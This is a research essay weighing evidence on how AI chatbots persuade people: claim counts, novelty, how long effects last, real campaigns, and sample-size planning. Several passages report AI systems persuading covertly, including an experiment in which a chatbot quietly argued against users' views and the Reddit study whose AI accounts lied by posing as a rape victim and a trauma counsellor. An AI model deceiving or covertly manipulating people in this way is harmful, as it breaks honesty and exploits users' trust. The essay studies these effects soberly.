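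### Slowing the AI down

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was the amount of text. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. It also replied in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages as short as the debaters'.

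Language models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers reset the target every day. If a model's messages had averaged 60 words halfway through the study and the goal was 51, the target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. This matched the average length to the goal, although individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

When the AI was restricted, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37.

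Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density predicted persuasiveness with an R² of 0.89. A line based on the average number of claims in each group accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. This figure does not measure how well claims explain why one person changed their mind and another didn't, because averages hide most of the variation between people. Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, including how much they wrote and how fast.

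The tie between the restricted AI and the debaters is hard to explain if claims are what persuades people. By the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, well outside the margin of error.

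Total length fits this comparison better. Multiplying words per message by the number of turns gives roughly 280 words for the coached debaters, 350 for the restricted AI and 1,900 for the ordinary AI. But across all the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or used each one better.

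The restricted models could draw on the same knowledge as the unrestricted ones but did no better than the debaters, so AI's advantage over these experts depended on writing more and faster. The experiment can't separate the effects of length, speed and the number of claims, because the restriction changed all three together.

### Why claim density is not novelty

A count of claims includes every fact, whether or not the reader already knew it. Suppose a message says that the federal minimum wage is $7.25, that it last rose in 2009, that full-time work at that rate pays about $15,000 a year, and that many states have set a higher minimum. It contains four fact-checkable claims. Someone who has followed the issue may already know all of them, while someone else may know none. The argument about food stamps could change the retired accountant's mind even though it needs few facts and none that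 are new to her.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade people, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim could add a little evidence. More claims could give the persuader a better chance of finding a point that matters to the listener. Or people could take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually.

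All three explanations can produce about the same result. If each extra claim adds 0.17 points, going from 12 to 37 claims adds 4.2 points. If each claim instead has a 5% chance of mattering to the reader, the chance that at least one matters is 1 − 0.95^n for n claims, or 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. If one or more such claims move the reader by 11 points in total, the average effect rises from 5.1 to 9.4 points, a gain of 4.3. A reader who is impressed by length alone could also move by the same amount.

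The explanations differ in what they predict for a reader who already knows every claim.

| Explanation | Why more claims would help | If the reader knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| Added evidence | Each claim gives another reason to agree | Little effect, unless she counts old evidence twice |
| A better chance of a hit | One claim may address what she cares about | Some effect, if it reminds her of something she had overlooked |
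| Number as a cue | A long list looks like a strong case | Much the same effect as on anyone else |

Older research supports more than one explanation. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985), Wood, Kallgren and Preisler found that people who could recall little about an environmental issue agreed more with a long message than a short one, while people who could recall more responded to the quality of the arguments. This fits the idea that some readers take length as a sign of a strong argument.

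Shelly Chaiken's *Heuristic versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (1980) found that the number of arguments mattered mainly to students who expected to discuss the topic later. The other students were influenced more by whether they liked the speaker. If the students who expected a discussion were the ones paying attention to the arguments, having more arguments may have persuaded them because of their content.

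In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge of the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among people with relatively more (the 75th). Differences by knowledge could help distinguish the explanations, but this one fits at least two of them. People who know less have more to learn, and Wood and colleagues found that they are also more likely to be impressed by length.

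The lead varied more with prior attitude. It was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those relatively favourable to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that part of this difference may be a ceiling effect. None of these measures records whether a participant had heard a particular argument before.

### Why feeling informed is weak evidence

After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned and how strong their partner's arguments were. Both ratings were about 11.8 points lower for the restricted AI than for the ordinary one. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much. One would expect this if the restriction mainly took away information.

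But people rated how much they had learned after they had changed their minds, or failed to. Someone who has just moved from 30 to 50 may conclude that she learned something. If the slow replies made people lose interest, they would be less persuaded, and might then report learning less because nothing had convinced them. The restriction would then lower both the ratings and persuasion, even if learning had no effect on persuasion.

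A fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that general impressions affect such ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking with the AI. The researchers had told it to use a single strategy, concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about seven strategies. The largest gap, 15.0 points, was for helping people plan when and how to act, compared with 10.3 points for its assigned strategy. As the researchers say, people who felt convinced may have given the AI high marks for everything.

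Walter came closer to measuring novelty for each person by asking participants how much of what the chatbot told them they had already known. In an experiment with 811 Americans on aid to Ukraine, people who talked with a persuasive chatbot reported more new information than people who talked with a neutral one. But the neutral chatbot was meant to make participants feel confident in their existing opinion, which required little new information. Participants also answered the question after the conversation, when they may have misremembered what they knew before it.

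Walter's results on learning in the immigration experiment are mixed. One analysis found that people who reported learning 10 points more, out of 100, moved 0.024 points further towards the middle of the seven-point scale. At that rate, people who reported learning as much as possible would move only about a quarter of a point further than people who reported learning nothing. Another analysis found that people who reported learning more ended up further from the middle.

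A statistical mediation analysis would not settle whether a chatbot persuades people by giving them new information. It estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as learning, but it assumes that nothing else affects both the learning and the attitude. Someone who likes the chatbot might rate it as more informative and also be more willing to agree with it. Testing people on specific facts before and after the conversation would separate learning from the feeling of having learned, but to show that the learning changed attitudes, researchers would also have to vary who learned which facts.

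### When asking for facts does not help

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts. Some chatbots received it, and others were told only to persuade. The table shows how much each version raised the share of people supporting the chatbot's side, compared with people who did not talk with a chatbot.

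| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
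| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

Asking for facts showed no overall benefit in the benchmark. It seemed to help Claude and Grok and to hurt GPT. In August, Claude improved by 0.7 points and Grok by 0.8, but each figure had a typical chance error of a little over 1 point, so these gains could easily be noise. The drop for GPT-4.1 is harder to dismiss as noise, and GPT-5 showed a larger drop.

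The models used more named sources and numbers when told to rely on facts, but conversations rated higher for sources and numbers changed attitudes no more than others. GPT-5 often suggested actions people could take outside the chat when it could choose its own approach. Such suggestions may help persuade people, and an instruction to concentrate on facts could have led the model to make fewer of them.

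At least two explanations could reconcile this with the 2025 experiments. Newer models may already supply many facts without being asked, so the instruction adds little. The researchers also rated how prominent evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims, and that rating may not distinguish a message with 15 claims from one with 35.

The results might also conflict because the experiments used different issues. The benchmark used the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, which Americans have argued about for years, while many of the 707 issues in the 2025 experiments were probably less familiar. If facts persuade only when they are new, asking a model for facts should help more on obscure issues. But the two sets of experiments also used different models, countries and outcome scales. A fairer test would give the same model the same instruction on familiar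 and obscure issues.

### How new AI arguments are

The evidence so far concerns how much AI tells people. Whether it tells them anything new also depends on which arguments it uses. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the questions from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered the same question. The researchers had five models from different companies write answers to these questions.

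A main argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with another argument from the same group in that debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the AI ones. In a debate about whether Americans were too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene while giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, and others wrote about religious purification rituals or how hygiene standards differ between cultures.

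This contrast is probably overstated, because Kim and colleagues used one representative argument for each model, which leaves out any variety in its other answers, and because newspaper editors have good reason to invite writers who disagree. When the researchers asked the models for varied sets of essays, 45% to 82% of a model's arguments were unique, depending on the model. But each model produced only about half of the arguments the human writers had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

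Seventy-seven percent of the AI arguments from the original test substantially overlapped with an argument by one of the human writers in the same debate. So AI mostly repeats points already in circulation, but many of those points may still be new to a particular reader. Suppose an issue has ten common arguments and a reader has heard three of them. A chatbot that picks six of the ten at random will give her 4.2 new ones on average.

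The similarity between models matters more in a second conversation. She now knows about 7.2 of the ten arguments. If another company's chatbot makes the same six points, she hears nothing new. If it picks six at random, she hears 1.7 new ones on average. When models make similar arguments, people may therefore stop hearing new ones sooner than you would expect from the number of chatbots.

Common arguments could also persuade people because they are common. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including several trained or designed to reflect human preferences. All six tended to prefer essays with a shared argument to essays with a unique one. If readers have similar tastes, AI may do well by choosing arguments that many people find plausible, as the rhetorical tradition would recommend. But automatic evaluators are only a rough guide to what persuades people, and they may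 share the models' preferences.

AI can broaden a discussion if people give it a wide range of arguments to choose from. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and made a list. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. In some groups, a chatbot compared the conversation with the list three times and each time raised an argument that nobody had mentioned.

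In the first experiment, groups with the chatbot covered an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 for groups without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the chatbot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labelled it. Participants with the chatbot also reported encountering more new arguments. But the chatbot checked only whether an argument was missing from the conversation, and an argument nobody had mentioned could still be familiar to everyone in the group. Vuk and colleagues also focused on what people said and how they rated the discussion, so their results do not show whether the added arguments changed anyone's opinion.

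False claims offer a rough test of whether novelty makes information more persuasive, because an invented fact is nearly always new to the reader. If people responded mainly to new information, false claims should persuade more than equally believable true ones. In the 2026 dialogue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. In 2025 they had found that more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant.

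This is only weak evidence against novelty as the main explanation, because the researchers did not assign individual claims at random, and many inaccurate claims may be familiar facts with a wrong figure or date. Some may also have sounded less plausible than the true ones, which could have cancelled out any advantage from being new.

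## Whether the effects last and appear outside surveys

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave in paid surveys, minutes after a conversation. Asking them again later gives a clue to what caused an effect, because the effect of a reminder should fade once people stop thinking about the subject, while a fact they have learned may stay with them.

### What a later measurement can separate

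Suppose the minimum wage message moves readers by 6 points, and a month later they are 1.5 points ahead of people who did not read it. Reminding readers of things they already knew may have contributed 4.5 points, which wore off, while a new fact contributed 1.5 points, which lasted because they all remembered it. Or each may have contributed 3 points, and the reminder's effect wore off while half of the new fact's effect disappeared as people forgot it. The follow-up gives the same result in both cases.

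The gap can also close without anyone forgetting the message. If a newspaper publishes the $15,000 figure during the month, the comparison group learns it too and catches up. Opposing messages can have a similar effect if they answer the point that readers found convincing, because people who never read the message hadn't been persuaded by that point.

Researchers could ask in the follow-up whether people still know the figure. This would help, but people often keep an opinion after forgetting the reason for it. How people read the message can also affect whether their opinion lasts, as in the casino study by Druckman and Leeper.

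### Follow-ups after one month and ten

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. For the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the figure was about a third, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In that report, David Rand, a senior author of both studies, put the figure for the British one at around half.

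In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 dialogue experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an effect of 12.9 points had reportedly fallen to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Effects on conspiracy beliefs seem to last better. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

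| Subject of the conversation | Delay | Effect at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues (2025) | One month | About 10 points | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates | One month | Almost 4 points | About a third |
| Conspiracy theories | Two months | 20% less belief | The reduction persisted |
| British policy proposals (2026) | Median of ten months | 12.9 points | Reportedly 1.9 points, or 15% |

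These results can't be fairly ranked by how well they lasted, because the delays and topics differ. American voters were in the middle of a presidential campaign and kept hearing from both sides, while many of the British issues probably got little coverage in the following month. People who give up a conspiracy theory may also rarely hear a good argument for returning to it.

The percentage of an effect that remains at follow-up is especially unreliable when the first effect is small. Suppose an effect falls from 4 points to 1.3, and the follow-up estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points. The true remaining effect could then be between 0 and about 3 points, or from 0% to nearly 80% of the original.

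Attrition, the loss of participants between the two measurements, also makes it harder to estimate how much of an effect lasts. Suppose 60% of people come back after a month. They had initially moved by 12 points and those who did not return had moved by 6, so the average for everyone was 9.6. If the people who came back are still 4 points ahead of the control group, the share remaining is 42% of the original average but only 33% of their own initial effect. The same data can therefore produce either the British figure or the American one, depending on which starting point is used. As with people who quit during a chat, attrition distorts the results more when it differs between groups.

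Still, if the ten-month result holds up, it means that fading slows down. An effect that shrank to 40% of its size every month would fall from 12.9 points to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but 1.9 points remained. Fading would slow if a reminder wore off within weeks and some learning stayed, but forgetting alone could produce the same curve, because people tend to lose much of what they learn quickly and the rest slowly.

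### Actions that do not need to wait

An effect that fades within a month can still matter if people act on it immediately. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults talk with chatbots for roughly seven minutes about one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone willing to sign then had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The control group chatted about something non-political.

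The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition when they could switch it to another charity, by 11.3 points in the first study. The evidence for an effect on effort was much weaker. People clicked the screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money, but this difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

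The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures compare versions of the chatbot, so we can't tell from them whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise. The result for the eight strategies is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

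In the first study, versions that left people feeling they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between this feeling and signing was −0.15. In the second study, giving facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but raised signing the least. The increase was still 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

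That range is narrow, which suggests that most of the effect came from something all eight strategies shared. The obvious candidate is spending several minutes thinking about the cause while a chatbot asks for a signature. The control group had the same chance to sign but had been talking about something else. If this explanation is right, action depended less on new arguments than on what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called presence, meaning how prominent something is in the audience's mind. That would also fit the finding that the effect on action was concentrated among existing supporters.

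People could sign the petition as soon as the conversation ended, but they usually have to wait to vote. Linch also doubts that the results on donations to Save the Children apply to ordinary giving, because the sums were so small.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Few people sit down with a chatbot in order to have their politics challenged. A more realistic worry is that a chatbot they use every day could slip in arguments as they go along. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups:

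- A custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
- An unmodified chatbot.
- An unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

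The smaller effect could easily be zero. If the groups were equal in size, nobody dropped out, and first and final attitudes correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even the top of that range is only a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

Differences in exposure to the arguments could explain the whole gap. The stealth chatbot could argue only when a user brought up economic policy, and many people use chatbots for months without mentioning it. Suppose only a tenth of the group ever did. An average effect of 0.034 across everyone would then mean 0.34 among those who heard any argument, about the same as in the open conversation. If nearly everyone brought it up, the arguments must have been very weak. The first case would imply a much larger effect on someone who talks politics with a chatbot every day than the second would.

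Chat logs could help distinguish them. People first raise the subject before the chatbot argues about it, so those who raised it at least once should be similar in the stealth and unmodified groups. Comparing only those people between the two groups would show how much the arguments moved people who received them.

The second possible explanation is attention. Someone who asks for help with a payroll spreadsheet may skim past a remark about the minimum wage. In an open conversation, the policy is the whole subject, and the chatbot can make dozens of claims about it.

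Covertness is harder to assess. There is little sign that people are much easier to persuade when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points, only about 1.8 less than in the standard version, and that difference could be due to chance. Covertness may even make a chatbot less persuasive, because one that has to go unnoticed can't argue at length. To isolate the effect of covertness, researchers would need another group whose chatbot announced its aim and otherwise behaved the same way.

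Timing also favoured the open conversation. It came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had little time to fade, while some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. Timing cannot explain the whole difference, though. If 40% of an effect of 0.36 survived for a month, 0.14 would be left, which is still four times the stealth effect.

The result is reassuring about repetition in ordinary use, but it does not contradict the laboratory work on the illusory truth effect. Kalla measured attitudes to a policy, while repetition mainly makes individual claims more believable. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, seeing the $15,000 figure again raises a reader's support for a higher minimum wage by only 1 point, or 0.033 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. The example illustrates how repetition could have an ordinary-sized effect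 on belief but an effect on attitudes as small as the one Kalla found.

The experiment also did not test repeated exposure to views users already hold, which is the kind of repetition they are more likely to encounter. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant was mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. An experiment in which a chatbot argues against its users cannot show whether months of such answers make people more certain of their views.

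### Looking for persuasion in real campaigns

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little sign of AI persuasion in the US midterms, though its influence should be visible in politics by now if AI is better than expert humans at changing minds. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject had gained a real audience, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

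The election result is weak evidence. Like the Erie County study, it has no comparison group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also very different from the conversations in the experiments. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, many altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe. Their failure is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot could persuade voters by answering their objections with facts.

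Tadepalli has a better case with text messages, which are a closer match. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.17 points. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept texting with the chatbot for an hour or more, far longer than a typical experiment lasts. But people that willing to talk to a campaign may well have supported it already.

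In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. An earlier article by Simon, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that people avoid information they disagree with and find reasons to discount it. The claim about avoidance is plausible, but the one about discounting is less so, at least as a general rule, because experiments in this field have repeatedly found that people shift their views when given facts against their own side.

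The best counterexample comes from Reddit, where users were not paid to read the arguments. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. They succeeded partly by lying, for example by posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so better arguments alone can't explain the result. But it suggests that covert persuasion can work on people who are paying attention. Unlike Kalla's participants, these users had asked for opposing arguments.

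Persuading voters with a chatbot is cheaper than traditional campaigning, even after including the high cost of getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that the total is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. That would make a campaign's budget go further without transforming an election.

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, at least for other purposes, and would not need to buy it. Suppose 50 million voters used a chatbot that quietly argued for one side of a policy, and half of them started on the other side. If the 1-point effect in Kalla's experiment is real and applies to that half, 250,000 people would change their answer. No single conversation would stand out, and nobody could identify the cause from an election result. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out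 zero, and people who change their opinion on one economic policy may not change their vote.

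## An experiment that separates new from familiar arguments

None of the AI persuasion experiments described so far controlled which arguments were new to each participant. Researchers could do this by fitting the message to what each person already knows, or by teaching a random half of the participants an argument in advance. Both designs below are illustrations, and their results are invented.

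### Fitting the message to each reader

The researchers start with 12 arguments for a $15 minimum wage. One is that $15,000 a year does not cover rent, and another is that taxpayers top up low wages through food stamps. A language model and an experienced campaign writer each write a 60-word paragraph for every argument. Each paragraph contains two fact-checkable claims, so that claim density is the same.

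Participants rate the policy from 0 to 100 and list every argument they know for it. Coders match the arguments on each list to those in the bank. A computer then randomly assigns participants to five groups, and everyone rates the policy again at the end.

| Group | What participants get | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | A chat about board games | 0.5 |
| B | The position that the minimum wage should be $15, without reasons | 1.5 |
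| C | An AI text with three arguments they listed | 3.5 |
| D | An AI text with three arguments they did not list | 7.5 |
| E | A human text with three arguments they did not list, chosen as in D | 6.5 |

Every text is about 180 words long and appears in the same chat window, with no author's name. The text for group B states the position and then discusses board games to reach that length.

Only people who list at least three arguments from the bank and leave out at least three can take part. The researchers have to apply this rule before assigning anyone to a group, because removing people with short lists from group C alone would leave that group better informed than the others. The rule also means that the experiment can't measure effects on people who know hardly any arguments, and these may be the people whose views a campaign can change most.

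Subtracting one group's average from another's gives the parts of the effect.

| Part | Comparison | Size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the position alone | B − A | 1.0 |
| Restating known arguments | C − B | 2.0 |
| Novelty | D − C | 4.0 |
| AI wording | D − E | 1.0 |

The first three parts add up to 7.0 points, the whole difference between D and A. That total already includes the 1.0 point for AI wording, since a human text with equally new arguments beats the unrelated chat by 6.0 points (E − A).

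A human writer who used the same arguments would have achieved 6.0 points of the 7.0-point effect found by comparing groups A and D. Researchers who ran only those two groups would credit the whole effect to the AI. The AI would deserve more credit if it had found arguments that a campaign writer would have missed, but here the researchers supplied the arguments.

The August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* had groups roughly like A, D and E, but none like B or C, and nothing required its chatbots and its advertisement to make the same arguments. Its results therefore can't be divided up in this way.

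### Known arguments may be stronger or weaker

The 4.0 points measure the effect of novelty only if the arguments people listed and the ones they didn't would have been equally persuasive had both been new. That is doubtful, since some arguments are famous because they are good. If the unlisted arguments were weaker, and this lowered group D's result by 1.5 points, the true effect of novelty would be 5.5 points.

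The bias could also go the other way. Someone who still opposes a $15 minimum wage after hearing five arguments for it presumably found those five unconvincing, but she has not had a chance to reject the rest. Some of the 4.0 points would then come from giving her arguments that suited her better, which might have convinced her just as well years ago.

Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing how the same argument affects people who had listed it and people who hadn't. The food stamp paragraph will appear with the same wording in group C for people who listed it and in group D for people who didn't. If it moves the second set of people more, the argument's general quality can't be the reason. But the computer only decided who went into each group, and it had no control over which arguments people already knew. People who know about food stamps and low pay probably follow welfare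 policy, and they may be harder to persuade with any argument about it.

Using the same paragraphs in both groups also avoids unintended differences in the text that could arise if a model wrote a fresh message for each person. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a text towards one feature is rarely "surgical" and tends to change others. For example, a model that has to find unfamiliar arguments might write in a more technical style.

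Statistical methods can adjust for some of these differences. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a way to estimate the effect of one feature of a text while adjusting for correlated features such as length. The adjustment relies on a numerical description of the texts. A very detailed description can reveal which version each text is, leaving no comparable texts across versions, while a coarse one misses differences that matter. No description of the text can capture novelty, because novelty depends on what each reader has already seen.

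### Making an argument familiar by chance

The second design avoids the difference in strength by using one argument for everybody and randomising who learns it beforehand. Few people can know the argument already, because researchers can't make them forget it. The food stamp argument might work. The researchers first exclude anyone who lists it.

In the first session, participants rate the policy. Half then read the food stamp argument among items on other subjects. The other half read an equally long history of the minimum wage that takes no side, so both halves think about the issue. A week later, a random half of each group reads an AI message that makes the food stamp argument in different words, while the rest have an unrelated chat. Everyone then rates the policy again.

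The next table shows how far each group's average shifted, compared with the group that got neither the early exposure nor the message.

| | No AI message | AI message | What the message adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Early exposure | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The message adds 6 points among people who had not seen the argument and 3 among people who had. Early exposure to the argument was random, so familiarity itself must have halved the effect. That exposure had already moved people by 2 points, so the message brought their total to 5, compared with 6 for people who read only the message. Comparing just these totals would make familiarity appear to reduce the effect by only 1 point.

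If the second reading only restored what people had forgotten since the first, those who saw the argument twice would end up at 6, like everyone else who had just read it. The message would then add 4 points, but it adds only 3. A real result like this, if precise enough, would suggest that something had happened during the week to weaken the effect of the second reading. People might have thought of objections, or recognised the argument and felt that someone was trying to persuade them.

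One limit of this design is that a single reading a week earlier makes an argument only mildly familiar compared with years of campaign advertisements. Another is that an experiment with one argument measures only the effect of that argument. The researchers could instead choose half a dozen little-known arguments and randomly assign one to each participant, which would give an average across arguments without requiring more people.

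### How many people it takes

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* defines power as the ability to distinguish signal from noise. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that this requires a true effect 2.8 times its standard error. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and it will do so 80% of the time if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.

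For the difference between two groups, this gives:

people per group = 2 × 2.8² × SD² × (1 − r²) / effect²

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is the correlation between first and final ratings. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, derive the factor 1 − r² and confirm it with simulated trials. With a standard deviation of 28 and a correlation of 0.8, detecting the 6-point effect takes:

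2 × 7.84 × 784 × 0.36 / 36 = about 123 people per group

The question about familiarity needs many more. The 3-point difference between the two effects depends on four averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large:

people per group = 4 × 2.8² × SD² × (1 − r²) / difference²

4 × 7.84 × 784 × 0.36 / 9 = about 984 people per group

Without the first rating, the factor of 0.36 disappears and the number rises to about 2,732.

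Finding out whether familiarity halves the effect takes eight times as many people per group as showing that the effect exists. It also takes twice as many groups, so the total rises from 246 people to 3,936. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, applies the same arithmetic to other cases. Each group would need to be only twice as large if familiarity removed the effect completely, and about four times as large if it removed 70% of the effect.

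A team that kept to 123 people per group would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the 3-point difference. A significant result would also overstate the difference, because an estimate would have to reach 5.9 points to be significant, almost twice the true figure.

Researchers running small studies may also be tempted to conclude that two effects differ because only one is significant. With 100 people per group, an estimate of 6 points for the unexposed would be significant and one of 3 points for the exposed would not. But the difference between them is only 0.9 standard errors, which is too small to show that the effects differ. Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons why so many underpowered studies seem to work.

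The first design is demanding for a different reason: some of its parts are small. By the first formula, measuring the 4.0 points for novelty requires 277 people per group, the 2.0 points for restating known arguments requires 1,107, and each of the 1-point parts requires 4,426. Five groups of 4,426 come to more than 22,000 people. A team interested only in novelty could run just groups C and D, with 554 people in total, but it still wouldn't know how much of the result came from the strength of the arguments.

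### When the assumptions are wrong

The figure of 984 is optimistic in several ways. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | People per group for the 3-point difference |
|---|---|
| As above | 984 |
| The ratings correlate at 0.7 | 1,394 |
| The ratings correlate at 0.5 | 2,049 |
| Asking first shrinks all effects by 20% | 1,537 |
| 20% of the unexposed already know the argument, and 10% of the exposed skip it | 2,008 |

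A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for political attitudes within one survey. When Jordan and colleagues compared separate groups, measuring attitudes beforehand cut the standard error by 31% to 48%, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.72 to 0.85. But the second design leaves a week between the ratings, and people's answers drift. In medical trials, where the gap is often longer, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* found that most correlations between patients' own ratings before and after treatment were between 0.4 and 0.6. Planning for a correlation of 0.7 would be safer than planning for 0.8.

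Jordan and colleagues found an average shrinkage of 20% when they asked for attitudes beforehand, which would reduce the difference here from 3 points to 2.4. Asking first is still worthwhile because the experiment would need 1,537 people per group, far fewer than the 2,732 needed without a first rating.

The last row uses a formula from Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* for trials in which some people do not get the treatment their group was meant to get:

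adjusted number = original number × 10,000 / (100 − c₁ − c₂)²

Here, c₁ is the percentage of the unexposed group who already know the argument, and c₂ is the percentage of the exposed group who never take it in. If c₁ is 20% and c₂ is 10%, the two groups differ in familiarity by only 70 percentage points instead of 100, so the sample has to double. Excluding people who list the argument lowers c₁, but not to zero, because people don't list every argument they know.

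A small pilot study gives a poor estimate of the expected effect. With 50 people per group, a true effect of 6 points could easily come out between about −1 and 13. If it came out at 9, the formula would give 55 people per group, and the main study would miss the true effect about half the time. Sealed Envelope advises planning medical trials around the smallest difference that would matter, which works equally well here.

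Borm and colleagues also point out that their formula assumes the same relationship between first and final ratings in every group. Persuasion can break this assumption. If a message moves opponents by 12 points and supporters by 2, the ratings of opponents and supporters move closer together in that group but not in the others. The researchers should then estimate the effect separately at different starting points, which requires even more participants.

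### Letting the AI hold a conversation

Researchers can't fix the text of a conversation in advance, but they can record it and randomise which arguments the AI may use.

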